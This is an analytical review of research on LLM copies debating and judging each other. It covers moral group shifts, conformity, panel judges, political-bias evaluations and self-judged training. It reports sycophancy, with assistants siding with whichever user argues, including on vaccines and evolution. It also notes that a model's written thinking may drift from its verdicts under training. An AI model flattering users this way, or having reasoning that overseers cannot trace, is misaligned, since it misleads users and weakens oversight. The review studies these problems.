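The researchers estimated how much working in a group multiplies the odds that a model's rating falls above any given point on the scale. For personal dilemmas, it multiplies the odds by e^0.594, or about 1.8. If a model working alone rated 30% of such actions above 4, it would rate about 44% of them above 4 in a group. The multiplier ranged from about 1.8 for GPT-4.1 to about 5.2 for Gemma 3. For GPT-4.1, the effect was significant only in groups of three.

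Human groups shift in the same direction, and earlier research traced this to greater attention to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues propose that models instead become less bound by rules or more impartial. Their evidence for impartiality is inconsistent. One of their questionnaires measures impartial beneficence (equal concern for strangers and family) separately from instrumental harm (willingness to hurt someone as a means to a good result). They report that groups scored higher on impartial beneficence overall, but their table of results by model has negative values for five of the six models, including −5.36 for Llama 3.3. Instrumental harm rose in five of the six. Unless the signs in one half of the table are reversed, most of the groups became more willing to cause harm without becoming more impartial.

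Another questionnaire varies whether an action breaks a rule and whether it has the best outcome. Across all the models, the only significant change was greater approval of actions that had the best outcome and broke no rule, and that was barely significant (p = 0.045). Groups of Llama 3.3 also became more approving of decisions with the worst overall outcomes, which a utilitarian would reject. "More utilitarian" may therefore be too specific a description of the change.

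It is also unclear how much of the shift comes from the discussion. A copy in a group reconsiders its rating over six rounds, and the main comparison doesn't include a model that reconsiders alone for as many rounds. Models often change their answers when asked to think again, even with nobody to persuade them.

Whether the shift is an improvement depends on one's moral view. A utilitarian could say that discussion helped the copies overcome an unjustified reluctance, while a doctor who has promised not to harm patients would be alarmed. Either way, a developer who tests a single copy and then deploys three that confer can't assume the group will apply the values found in the test.

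### Who commits first

The order of speaking also matters when models assign blame. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025, revised 2026) tested this in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*. From about 3,000 "Am I the Asshole" posts on Reddit, they used the 1,000 on which commenters disagreed most. The debaters were always different models, so the results are only indirect evidence about copies.

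Each model gave a verdict and an explanation in every round, and the debate ended when the models agreed or after four rounds. In the parallel version, they answered at the same time and then read each other's replies, while in the sequential version they took turns. The researchers also asked each model alone for a verdict on each post, three times.

| | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
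|---|---|---|---|
| Blames only the other party, alone (%) | 75–77 | 51–53 | 26–27 |
| Blames only the other party, first parallel round (%) | 79–85 | 55–56 | 51–52 |
| Changes its first verdict, parallel debate (% of posts) | 0.6–3.1 | 28–34 | 33–41 |
| Odds multiplier for its own previous verdict | 8.3 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Odds multiplier for a verdict just given by another model | 9.2 | 1.0 | 5.2 |

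Gemini blamed only the other party about twice as often in the first round of a debate as it did alone (its first two rows), and its first-round verdict matched its solo verdict on only about 54% of the posts. It had not yet read anything from its opponent in that round, so the debate instructions alone seem to have changed many of its verdicts.

The third row understates how often Claude and Gemini changed their verdicts when they disagreed with another model, because it includes posts on which the models agreed from the start. Claude and GPT-4.1 initially disagreed on 34% of the posts. Claude changed its verdict in about 83% of those debates, and GPT-4.1 in about 9%.

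GPT-4.1 behaved quite differently when the two models answered in turn. When Claude went first, nearly 90% of debates ended in agreement in the first round. When GPT-4.1 went first, only 40% did, compared with the 66% of posts on which the two agreed without seeing each other's verdicts. So GPT-4.1 mostly followed Claude, while Claude disagreed with GPT-4.1 more often after seeing its verdict than when answering blind.

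The odds multipliers in the table come from a statistical model that separates a debater's tendency to repeat itself from its tendency to follow others. If GPT-4.1 were otherwise equally likely to choose either of two verdicts, a vote for one of them from a model that had just spoken would raise its chance of choosing that verdict from 50% to about 90%. Claude's chance would barely change.

GPT-4.1 therefore appears to resist changing a verdict it has already given, but to go along with others if it has not yet given one. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) found a similar pattern on factual questions. The small model Qwen3.5-4B gave in to a unanimous majority 8% of the time when it could see its earlier answer, and 89% when the researchers hid it. A model that seems convinced of its position in a debate may partly just be staying consistent with what it has already written.

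The order in which the models spoke could change who got the blame. In debates among all three models, more than 70% of the posts ended with only the other party blamed when GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last. That effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

Copies of a model would probably agree at the start more often than different models do. If they spoke in turn and the model followed earlier speakers as readily as GPT-4.1 does, the first copy might decide almost every case, though Sachdeva and van Nuenen didn't test this.

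The researchers also tested whether instructing the models to agree made a difference. The default instructions prioritized finding the correct verdict. When agreement was given equal weight, GPT-4.1 and Gemini failed to agree on 7.3% of posts, down from 17.4%, and GPT-4.1 and Claude on 6.2%, down from 9.4%. The third pair, Claude and Gemini, agreed slightly less often. Consensus rates therefore rose in two of the three pairings, although the paper says they did not rise.

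### What an opponent can add

A model that has to answer yes or no may leave out most of the case for the other answer. In a debate, an opponent has to make that case. The finding that models give more evidence when they argue against their beliefs suggests that a model can argue well for considerations it would otherwise have left out, which supports this argument for debate.

Debaters also sometimes adopt considerations that another debater raised. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had a model label the values in each explanation, such as honesty or empathy. When Claude or Gemini changed its verdict, it often added a value related to personal freedom that GPT-4.1 had already raised. When debaters began in disagreement and ended in agreement, the overlap in their values rose by 30% to 60%, compared with 6% to 17% when they never reached agreement. The models may have taken up each other's reasons,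 or they may have copied the explanation along with the verdict.

Copies of a model can add less to each other's answers because they were trained on the same data. *Can LLMs deliberate?* reports on 1,980 discussions among groups of five model agents on topics from citizens' assemblies. The quality of discussion was about the same as among people (scores of 2.94 and 2.98), but the range of perspectives was much narrower, with a diversity score of 6.5 against 18.8. A debate between copies could still bring out more than a single answer, though less than a group of people would. It should be compared with a single answer to a request for both sides, which takes much less computation. GPT-4o's plain reply about vegetarianism already listed considerations for each side.

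### A debating panel against a single judge

Developers can also have the judges debate. *Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared a single judge with a panel of two copies of the same model, one told to be strict and the other lenient. The two scored a text separately, then read each other's scores and reasons and revised their own four times. The panel's score was the average of their final scores. Six models judged 600 Korean essays and 700 news summaries on a scale of 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the results with human scores.

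The table gives averages over the six models. The error is the square root of the average squared gap between the judge's score and the human score, so lower is better. The rank correlation measures how closely the judge's ranking of the texts matches the human ranking, so higher is better.

| Judge | Error, essays | Error, summaries | Rank correlation, essays | Rank correlation, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
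| Single judge | 0.644 | 0.682 | 0.504 | 0.458 |
| Two neutral copies | 0.733 | 0.687 | 0.451 | 0.447 |
| Strict and lenient copies | 0.935 | 0.813 | 0.424 | 0.409 |
| Single strict judge | 0.973 | 0.884 | 0.499 | 0.447 |
| Single lenient judge | 0.582 | 0.498 | 0.478 | 0.417 |

The panel of a strict and a lenient copy did worse than the single judge on every measure. Most of the decline seems to come from the strict and lenient roles, since two neutral copies came close to the single judge, at least on the summaries. With Qwen3.5-27B, the neutral panel had a smaller error than the single judge on both tasks, so discussion doesn't always increase error.

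The strict copy had more influence than the lenient one. Working alone, a strict judge scored the essays about 0.75 points lower than people did, and a lenient one about 0.09 higher. The midpoint between them is about 0.33 below people's scores, but the panel scored the essays 0.59 below. The instructions may have contributed to this, because they told the strict copy to assume that an essay had flaws. They also told both copies to accept only points they could verify in the text, and it may be easier to point to a flaw than to prove a strength.

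Song and colleagues' conclusion that the single judge matches people best holds for ranking, but the lenient judge had the smallest error on both tasks. People gave fairly high scores, so leniency alone may have brought the lenient judge's scores closer to theirs without making it any better at telling texts apart.

These tasks differ from moral dilemmas because human scores are a reasonable target for an essay, even if two raters can be wrong. Still, the experiment shows that averaging two opposed roles may not produce a balanced view. A moral panel with one copy looking for wrongdoing and another looking for excuses could be biased in the same way, and its developers would find the bias much harder to notice without accepted scores.

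Mixing models doesn't necessarily help either. When Song and colleagues gave the strict and lenient roles to different models, no combination beat the best single judge. In *CLIN* (2026), a debate among Gemini, GPT-5 and Claude judged creativity in short Persian literary texts about as well as a simple majority vote did.

### Agreement and better judgment

*Beyond Consensus* shows that copies of a model can reach agreement through debate and still score essays less accurately than the model judging alone. The strict and lenient copies of Qwen3.5-9B, one of the models tested, began a full point apart and were within 0.09 points of each other after one exchange. The score they agreed on was far below the human score, and the panel's error was 1.077, compared with 0.640 for the same model alone.

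To find out why copies come to agree, researchers need to know how each copy would have answered without seeing the others' responses. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five copies of GPT-4o multiple-choice questions with known answers. When the copies disagreed on a question, each answered it again under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning.

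The copies changed 37% of their answers even when alone. Of the answers they kept when alone, they switched 29.3% to another copy's answer when they could see what the others had chosen. Of these 960 switches, 349 changed a wrong answer to a right one, 295 changed a right answer to a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

Reading the others' reasoning helped individual copies. On the disputed questions, 45.9% of their answers were right afterward, compared with 42.2% after reconsidering alone. But the majority vote over all 4,900 questions was right 77.35% of the time in both conditions. Debate corrected 107 majority verdicts but made another 107 wrong, and it used 57% more text.

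The copies also tended to side with the majority. In a test where the researchers controlled the other four answers, a copy was right 14% of the time when one of the four was correct and 89% of the time when three were. On a moral question, most copies usually give the answer the model already favors, so following the majority would strengthen that leaning. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* predicts that a group can suddenly develop a shared bias once conformity passes a threshold that depends on the models' initial bias and on how random their answers are.

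A copy that gives in may also retain information that conflicts with its new answer. Ni and Zou asked models for facts such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, and examined their internal activity as they answered. Models that had adopted the majority's wrong city often still represented the country they had used to reach their original answer. This shows that agreement in the text can overstate agreement in the reasoning behind it, but it doesn't prove a hidden disagreement, because a model can work out the country from the question alone.

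When a question has no consensus answer, nobody can sort the switches into improvements and mistakes as Hao and colleagues did. Agreement is also easy to produce by changing the procedure. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents representing different stakeholders debated ethical questions, and reports full consensus in only 6% of debates after three rounds. When the researchers merged the agents' demands into one proposal and allowed only a vote to accept or reject it, the figure rose to 95%. The proposal included nearly all the changes the agents had asked for, so they were not merely conforming. But they could not vote to accept only part of it, and none of them had rejected an earlier compromise outright, though they had still asked for different changes to it.

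Researchers can still rule out some poor reasons for agreement without an answer key. They can check whether the verdict stays the same when a different copy speaks first, and whether a copy that reconsiders alone reaches it too. They can also show the copies each other's reasons but hide the verdicts, to see whether the reasons alone persuade them. *Diagnostic MultiAgentDebate* similarly looks for signs such as one agent dominating or the group settling too early. Its measures matched people's preferences among debates better than consensus did, although many of the people who prefer a debate may still reject its verdict.

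## Political claims written and judged by the same model

Researchers also study a model's politics by having copies of it debate, then checking whether reading both sides changes the opinion it gives. Developers also have models grade political answers from other models in the same family. The political leanings these tests find depend heavily on the test. Models from rival companies agreed strongly with each other's political statements until the prompt attributed the statements to an author from a particular country. Models that leaned left on a Swiss questionnaire mostly sided with centre parties on real referendums. Several models took a position when a user asked for their opinion but dropped it when the user argued instead.

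### Two copies debate in front of a third

*Bias in the Mirror* (Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis, 2025) tests how firmly a model holds its views by having it debate itself. One copy rates its agreement with a statement from −10 to 10. Two other copies then debate the statement in four turns, one told to disagree completely and the other to agree completely. The first copy reads the debate and rates the statement again. It has no persona and gets no extra training, so the researchers attribute any change in its rating to the debate.

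Most of the statements come from the Political Compass, an online test of 62 items on subjects such as the economy, religion and sex. The researchers added some misinformation and some nonsense, such as the claim that drawing circles is healthier than drawing triangles. They asked eight models each question 20 times to measure random variation, and ran five debates per question. In a second version, they instructed the copy defending the model's original view to debate badly, so it hesitated and argued vaguely.

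The table shows how many points the ratings moved. The first column of figures shows the ordinary variation (standard deviation) when a model answers again.

| Model | Repeats, politics | Fair debate, politics | Weak defender, politics | Fair debate, economy | Weak defender, economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.36 | 2.49 | 3.39 | 1.69 | 5.17 |
| Mistral Large | 1.30 | 1.85 | 4.79 | 0.50 | 3.10 |
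| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.18 | 3.45 | 3.60 | 1.88 | 3.42 |
| Llama 3.1, small version | 0.09 | 8.82 | 8.91 | 10.28 | 10.80 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

For every model except Jais, an Arabic-English model, the paper's figures for political questions are identical to its averages over all questions. The averages are probably wrong, because Qwen2's reported overall shift of 0.28 after fair debates looks too small for an average that includes a shift of 4.52 on religion.

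GPT-4 moved about three times as far on economic statements when its original view had a weak defender, so its ratings seem to respond to how well each side argues. The small Llama model moved 9 to 11 points either way. It may simply follow the last speaker. The copy that agrees with the statement always speaks last, and the researchers never reversed the order.

The size of a shift also doesn't show its direction. In one published example, the model's support for adoption by same-sex couples rose from 8 to 10 after the debate, so exposure to the opposing side strengthened its original position.

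### When the model doesn't move

Rennard and colleagues interpret a small shift as a sign of strong bias and a complete reversal as a sign that the model has no fixed bias. By this measure, Qwen2 is the most biased model in the table and the small Llama is the least biased. However, a small shift can also have causes other than bias.

The second request reminds the model of its first score, which may have made it less likely to change its answer. Ni and Zou's small model switched to a majority's answer far less often when it was shown its own earlier one. In one published example, the model had answered −8 to the claim that a company's only social responsibility is profit, but the reminder gives its original answer as 8. That could be a typing error in the paper. If the model did receive that prompt, its new answer of −2 isn't simply a response to the debate.

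Another reason is that the opponent is a copy with the same blind spots, so a view may survive this debate but fail against a better opponent.

People who have thought an opinion through may also keep it after a debate, and it would be odd to call them more biased than people who agree with whoever spoke last. Twenty people rated 16 of the statements before and after reading debates, and none changed their rating on abortion by even one point. They had probably heard the arguments before.

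The results also vary by language, but less consistently than the researchers suggest. They repeated the test in Arabic and Chinese with some models and concluded that models change position more easily in Chinese and are more rigid in Arabic. But GPT-4 moved further in Arabic in five of the six categories after fair debates, and moved further in Chinese in five of six only when one debater was weak. On questions about sex, Mistral Large's average shift after fair debates was 7.81 points in Arabic and 0.09 in Chinese.

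### Statements with and without a named author

A judge's assessment of a text may also depend on who supposedly wrote it. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models for "the right position to hold" on 24 topics, including vaccine mandates, Taiwan's sovereignty and the war in Gaza. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek's R1, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral Large. Each wrote 50 short statements per topic, for a total of 4,800.

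All four models then rated their agreement with every statement from 0 to 1 under ten conditions. In the blind condition, they saw only the topic and the text. In the other nine, the prompt also attributed the text, usually falsely, to "a person", to a person from China, France or the United States, to an unspecified language model, or to one of the four models by name.

In the blind condition, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writer and rater. Germani and Spitale see this as evidence against the popular idea that each company's model has its own ideology. But the models wrote only the position they considered right, and nobody wrote the opposite one, so a model that agreed with any sensible-sounding paragraph would score just as high.

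The healthcare statement from OpenAI's model favoured a mix of public funding and private innovation, and DeepSeek's favoured regulated competition among several payers. The statements from Grok and Mistral supported a single public payer. Yet average agreement stayed above 85% for every pairing. A country would have to choose between these systems, so the ratings are weak evidence of which one a model would choose.

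Taiwan was the clearest exception. DeepSeek's average agreement was 91.7% with its own statements on the subject and 56.3% with Grok's.

Agreement fell in all four models when the prompt named a Chinese author. On international politics, it fell by 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok, 4.5 for Mistral and 2.6 for o3-mini, though Mistral's drop was not statistically significant. DeepSeek rated one statement in favour of Taiwanese independence 0.85 when the author was "a person" and 0 when the author was "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese author should hold to the One-China principle. Grok's rating of a statement in favour of publicly funded healthcare fell from 0.95 to 0 when the author was American, on the grounds that the proposal didn't fit the American system.

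These explanations suggest that the models sometimes rated how well a statement suited its supposed author, even though the prompt asked how much they agreed with it. Such a rating can't serve as a verdict on Taiwan or healthcare. It also differs from general hostility to Chinese authors, since the researchers saw no such effect on environmental topics, and DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements about Gaza when they were attributed to a Chinese author.

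Attributing statements to an unspecified language model changed average agreement by less than one point. Three of the four models agreed less with statements attributed to them, but Mistral's agreement on the origin of COVID-19 was 98.3% under its own name and about 95% under the other models' names. DeepSeek rated one statement on Taiwanese independence 0.50 in the blind condition and 0 when the prompt falsely named DeepSeek as the author. That prompt used the label "Deepseek Reasoner, a LLM from China", so the drop could be due to the mention of China rather than the authorship.

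In a release from the University of Zurich, Spitale concludes that language models should be "useful assistants, but never judges". That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports, because a developer can often remove the author's name before the judge sees the text. Removing the name won't always work, since a phrase like "our government in Beijing" reveals much of the same information.

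### Developers' evaluations of their own models

Anthropic has reported on political bias in each of its models since Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Its Paired Prompts method gives a model two opposing requests, such as an essay in favour of a wealth tax and an essay against it. The grader reads both essays and decides whether the model helped equally well with each. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), the evaluation also covers how well a model engages with opposing perspectives and how often it refuses to answer. Refusals need separate attention because a model that refused both requests would have treated them equally.

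Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the November 2025 evaluation and was also one of the models tested. Judging the two replies together offers some protection against leniency, since a grader that is too generous will usually be generous to both. It offers less protection against gaps in the grader's knowledge. If Claude leaves out the best argument against a wealth tax because it rates that argument as weak, a grader from the same family may also rate it as weak and not flag the omission.

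To check for this kind of problem, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a subsample of 250 prompts. Claude's grades came from the probabilities it assigned to the possible ratings, while GPT-5's came from the rating it wrote, because its probabilities weren't available. Anthropic therefore couldn't match the two graders' thresholds exactly, which may account for some of the 8% of pairs on which they disagreed.

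The 92% agreement doesn't show that the grades were politically neutral, because GPT-5 may share Claude's blind spots. In Germani and Spitale's blind ratings, models from four companies agreed with almost everything any of them wrote about politics.

Human graders would share fewer of these blind spots, though they have their own. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by the political economist Andrew Hall and two colleagues in which users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. The researchers made many models more neutral with a small change to the prompt, and more users trusted the result. A user may mistake an unwelcome fact for slant. But a model could write equally good essays for both parties on request, as Paired Prompts requires, and still sound partisan when someone asks an ordinary question.

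OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, from October 2025, is closer to that ordinary use. It describes scoring ChatGPT's written replies to realistic prompts on several kinds of bias. MediaPost reports that when the model was biased, it usually presented a political opinion as its own, covered one side where several were warranted, or used language that amplified the user's slant. It rarely refused political questions or dismissed the user's view. By OpenAI's measure, GPT-5 was less biased than any of the company's earlier models.

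A grader of single replies can't compare replies to two users, so it needs a rule for when several perspectives are "warranted", which is partly a political judgment. OpenAI also left out replies that involve web search, although the choice of sources is an obvious source of slant. It designed the evaluation for training models as well as testing them. If a developer trains a model to do well on a measure, a better score shows that the model has learned the developer's standard, which gives no reassurance to people who reject that standard.

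Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias or way to measure it. It has published its test design and grading criteria in *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, so outsiders can repeat the test with a different grader.

### A questionnaire and a ballot

The choice of questions could decide the result even if everyone trusted the grader. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) compared two measures of the same models' politics in Switzerland. The first was Smartvote, a questionnaire that helps Swiss voters find parties and candidates who share their views. Barmettler gave its 75 questions to 66 models and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The second was a set of 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026. Barmettler asked nine leading models to read the government's official summary of each proposal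 and vote yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost every time, which left eight.

Smartvote answers run from 0 (no) through 25 and 75 to 100 (yes). A model's agreement with a party is

A = 100 × (1 − mean(d²) / 100²),

where d is the difference between the model's answer and a party member's. If the model answers "rather yes" (75) and the member "rather no" (25), d is 50 and they agree by 75%. On a referendum, a yes against a party's recommended no counts as zero agreement. Agreement therefore looks higher on the questionnaire, and the more useful comparison is which party each model agrees with most.

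On the Smartvote questionnaire, the models' agreement was generally highest with the Social Democrats and the Greens and lower with parties further to the right. On the referendums, five of the eight models agreed most with the Centre party. Agreement with the Social Democrats was 4 percentage points higher than with the Centre on the questionnaire, but 22 points lower on the referendums.

Barmettler also reports that a model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict its leaning on the referendums (correlation −0.25, p = 0.55). This is much weaker evidence that the instrument matters than the change in which party the models agreed with most. It rests on only eight models, so by a standard approximation the true correlation could lie anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.55. The models' questionnaire answers were also so similar that there was little variation to make predictions from.

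It isn't fully clear why the models move away from the left when they vote on concrete proposals instead of principles. Barmettler's preferred explanation is that models support progressive principles but reject concrete changes when faced with the trade-offs. Grok 4.20 voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects nearly everything will seem to have moved away from the left. But the other six models voted yes between 45% and 65% of the time, so a tendency to reject change can't explain much of their shift.

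The questionnaire was also fairly concrete. One question asked about a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The prompts included arguments for and against, whereas the main referendum test included only the summary. The two also covered different proposals, and the questionnaire used party members' answers while the referendum test used official party recommendations.

Memory is another possible cause. GPT-5.4 voted with the Swiss majority in 97.9% of the referendums, and its training data may have included the results. Barmettler argues that this wouldn't affect which party a model agrees with, but it could if centre parties are usually on the winning side, since a model that repeated the results would then look centrist. Two older models did about as well on votes held after their release, but there were only eight such votes for each, so this doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 relied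 on memory.

Some models' votes depended heavily on the language of the ballot. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 97.9% of the referendums, while Mistral did so on 50%. Llama 4 Maverick voted yes 65% of the time in German and 94% in Italian.

In the questionnaire results, leading models from 19 families showed 92.3% agreement on average, compared with 88.6% among politicians within a single party. A second grader from another company, such as GPT-5 in Anthropic's check, may therefore add less political variety than a second member of the same party would.

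### Asking for an opinion and arguing about it

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 assistants in conversation, which neither Swiss test did. Claude Opus 4.6 played the user in five-turn conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. The 38 topics included abortion, privatisation and whether Lula was a better president than Bolsonaro.

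In the direct version, the user asks for the assistant's opinion and keeps pressing. In the debate version, the user argues about the topic without ever asking for the assistant's opinion. The researchers ran each version with a user who supports the claim, one who opposes it and one who is undecided. Another model, Qwen3.5-397B, judged whether the assistant's last reply agreed with the claim, disagreed, stayed neutral or refused to engage. An assistant counted as sycophantic on a topic if it sided with both the supporter and the opponent. It counted as holding a position if it gave the same answer to at least two of the three users and didn't take the opposite side with the third.

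The table shows the percentage of topics in each group.

| Assistant | Sycophantic, direct | Sycophantic, debate | Holds a position, direct | Holds a position, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1 | 86.8 | 31.6 | 10.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.2 | 94.7 | 21.1 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3 | 76.3 | 39.5 | 21.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7 | 36.8 | 55.3 | 55.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 31.6 | 23.7 | 55.3 | 60.5 |
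| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.3 | 7.9 | 50.0 | 60.5 |
| Median of all 13 | 50.0 | 78.9 | 39.5 | 18.4 |

According to the paper's abstract, sycophancy is two to three times as common in debate, but the medians give a ratio of about 1.6. The difference between assistants is larger. Once the users argued, Gemini sided with both of them on most topics, while Haiku hardly ever did.

The two versions also differ less in content than their names suggest. In the direct version, users who took a side both argued for it and asked for the assistant's opinion. In the debate version, the judge had instructions to consider whether the assistant conceded the user's arguments. A person can concede a good argument for legal abortion and still oppose legal abortion, so some of the extra sycophancy may come from the scoring.

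Much of the difference is in how soon the assistants took the user's side. The judge assessed every turn of 300 conversations. In the direct version, the share of replies that matched the user's side rose from 22% on the first turn to 71% on the last. In debate, it rose from 41% to 78%, and a one-question test would have missed most of the change in both versions.

The judge, Qwen3.5, was also one of the 13 assistants tested. It doesn't seem to have favoured itself much, because it labelled itself sycophantic on 92.1% of topics in debate. The choice of judge still affects some results. When four models judged the same 300 conversations, they all agreed on 70.3%. Grok 4.2 called 21% of the replies neutral, while the other three each called 10% to 13% neutral.

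In another of their experiments, when an assistant had been neutral with the undecided user, Opus persuaded it to take the user's side in 83.6% of conversations, and the much smaller Sabiazinho-4 did so in 77.3%. When the assistant already held a position, Opus reversed it 71% of the time and Sabiazinho-4 58.6%. An assistant's resistance thus depends partly on its opponent's skill, which matters for interpreting the self-debates because the opponent there is only as skilled as the model itself.

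### Claims with an answer and disputes over values

Equal treatment is a reasonable standard for whether to have a wealth tax, because people can agree about the tax's effects and still disagree about whether it is fair, but it is a bad standard for vaccine safety. A model asked for one article saying that vaccines are safe and another saying that they are dangerous would do well on a test like Paired Prompts if it made both equally convincing. Someone has to decide which topics deserve equal treatment before grading starts, and agreement between graders can't show that the choice was right.

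A model's unchanged rating also means something different when the claim has a correct answer. Rennard and colleagues included the claim that 5G networks harm the population. A model that rates this −10 before and after the debate is right, but they would interpret its unchanged rating as a sign of bias. Their human participants were more open to persuasion on misinformation than on religion or race, which does not reflect well on them.

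Nogueira and colleagues separated six scientific topics from the political, philosophical and economic ones. When users asked directly, the large assistants almost always held to the evidence on climate change, homeopathy and the shape of the Earth. In debate, some of them agreed with the user on vaccines, climate change or evolution, whichever side the user took. An assistant that agrees with both sides contradicts itself, and on a scientific question the evidence can show which reply was wrong, but on abortion nobody can show this.

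Many political claims mix questions of evidence with questions of value. The researchers' list of political and value topics includes whether Lula is corrupt and whether printed ballots are safer than electronic voting, and both depend heavily on evidence. Germani and Spitale include the origin of COVID-19 and the rights of ethnic minorities in the same overall average. One remedy is to split such claims before grading them. For example, economists can study whether a wealth tax would raise much money, even if they are unsure of the answer, so a grader could mark a reply down for misstating the evidence. A developer might want the model to help both sides equally in arguing whether the tax would be fair.

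## Training a model on its own moral verdicts

A developer who uses a model to grade political answers can discard the grades if they turn out to be biased. Once the developer has used the grades as training rewards, the bias is part of the model and much harder to remove.

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind had a small model argue about dilemmas from novels, judge its own arguments against each other and learn from the results. Afterwards, its verdicts depended much less on the order of the options, and its advice was more direct. But it still sided with whoever told the story roughly as often as before, accepted users' assumptions slightly more often and did slightly worse at picking the moral of a fable. The researchers had expected that learning to argue well would help the model judge well, but apparently it didn't for this model.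 It is unclear whether the self-judging caused this, because they never trained the model with a different judge.

### Dilemmas from four novels

The dilemmas come from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger model, Gemma-4 31B, read the novels in pieces, extracted 185 dilemmas, and wrote out each one's facts and two competing duties as logical statements. The researchers then ran these statements through Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of statements can all be true together. They wanted conflicts with no easy compromise, since a model could otherwise win the argument by proposing one.

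For example, a man may have no legal way to feed a starving child, but be able to steal bread. One duty requires him to take the bread if the child is starving, and the other forbids him to take it. Each duty is compatible with the facts, but the two contradict each other, so the dilemma passes. Of the 185 candidates, 156 passed.

This check is limited because it covers only what the extracting model wrote down. The man in the story could beg or ask a neighbour, but Z3 can't account for options that the model didn't encode. The instructions also encouraged the model to write one duty as the negation of the other, which makes a contradiction easy to produce. Z3 treats both duties as absolute, so it can't represent the view that feeding a child matters more than obeying the law.

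The instructions contain a faulty example. It uses the bread story but lists the theft among the facts, which makes the duty not to steal impossible to fulfil, so Z3 would reject the example.

### 56 verdicts on eight answers

The researchers trained Gemma-4 E4B, which they call the 4B model. They paired each dilemma with each of five ethical frameworks (Kantian deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory) to make 780 prompts. In each prompt, they told the model to act as a scholar of one framework, resolve the dilemma strictly within it and recommend a course of action.

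The model wrote eight answers to each prompt. All eight argued from the same framework and could recommend the same action, so this wasn't a debate with assigned sides. The model then judged all 28 pairs of answers, each in both orders, which gave 56 verdicts per prompt and more than 40,000 in each of the two passes through the prompts.

The judge's instructions list 15 qualities of a good argument, such as premises that support the conclusion, clear language and replies to likely objections. The list doesn't include whether the recommended action is right. After considering the 15 qualities, the judge picked a winner on logic, rhetoric, dialectic (how well the argument helps to settle the issue) and overall quality. Only the overall verdict counted towards the reward.

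The researchers scored presentation flips as ties. The judge and the answerer were the same network throughout, so every update to the answerer also changed the judge.

### From verdicts to an update

The wins, losses and ties determine a strength s for each answer. The researchers used the Rao-Kupper model, a method from 1967 for ranking competitors who sometimes draw. The probability that answer i beats answer j is

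P(i beats j) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + ν e^(sⱼ)),

where ν is a number above 1 that sets how common ties are. With an illustrative ν of 1.5 and two equally strong answers, each wins with probability 1/2.5, or 40%, which leaves 20% for a tie. If e^s is three times as large for the first answer as for the second, the first wins 67% of the time, loses 18% and ties 15%.

The calculation finds the strengths that best explain the results. It also pulls every strength towards a neutral value, because an answer that won all seven of its pairings would otherwise have infinite strength.

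The reward r is this strength minus a penalty for length:

rᵢ = sᵢ − 0.30 × (length of answer i − average length) / (standard deviation of length).

An answer one standard deviation longer than the average of the eight therefore loses 0.30. The final step compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others in its group, leaving out the answer itself:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / (G − 1),

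where G is the number of answers, here eight. To keep the arithmetic short, imagine three answers with rewards of 0.8, 0.2 and −0.4. The first has an advantage of 0.8 − (0.2 − 0.4)/2 = 0.9, the second has 0 and the third has −0.9. The update makes the model more likely to write answers like the first and less likely to write answers like the third. A further penalty keeps the model close to its original version.

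Since the advantage is relative, it can't penalise a fault that all eight answers share. If every answer rests on the same doubtful assumption, one of them still wins. This happened with length. Within a group, the length penalty removed almost all of the judge's preference for longer answers, yet the average answer grew from 780 to 1,078 words during training because all eight grew together.

### Why training skips the thinking

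The model writes out its thinking in a separate block before each answer. The researchers applied the reward only to the visible answer, a method they call masked thinking. Developers sometimes read a model's thinking to find out how it reached a decision, but this works only if the model has no incentive to make the thinking look good. If the reward also covered the thinking, the model could learn to write whatever thinking tends to precede a winning answer, even if it had little to do with the verdict.

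Masking can't fully protect the thinking, because the same network writes both the thinking and the answers, and changing one can change the other. In this experiment, the thinking shrank from 392 to 265 words while the answers grew, and the overlap in vocabulary between the two fell by 35%. Vocabulary overlap is a crude measure, since an answer can follow from earlier thinking without repeating its words. Still, verdicts were probably harder to trace back to the thinking after training than before.

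### The 4B model as a judge of arguments

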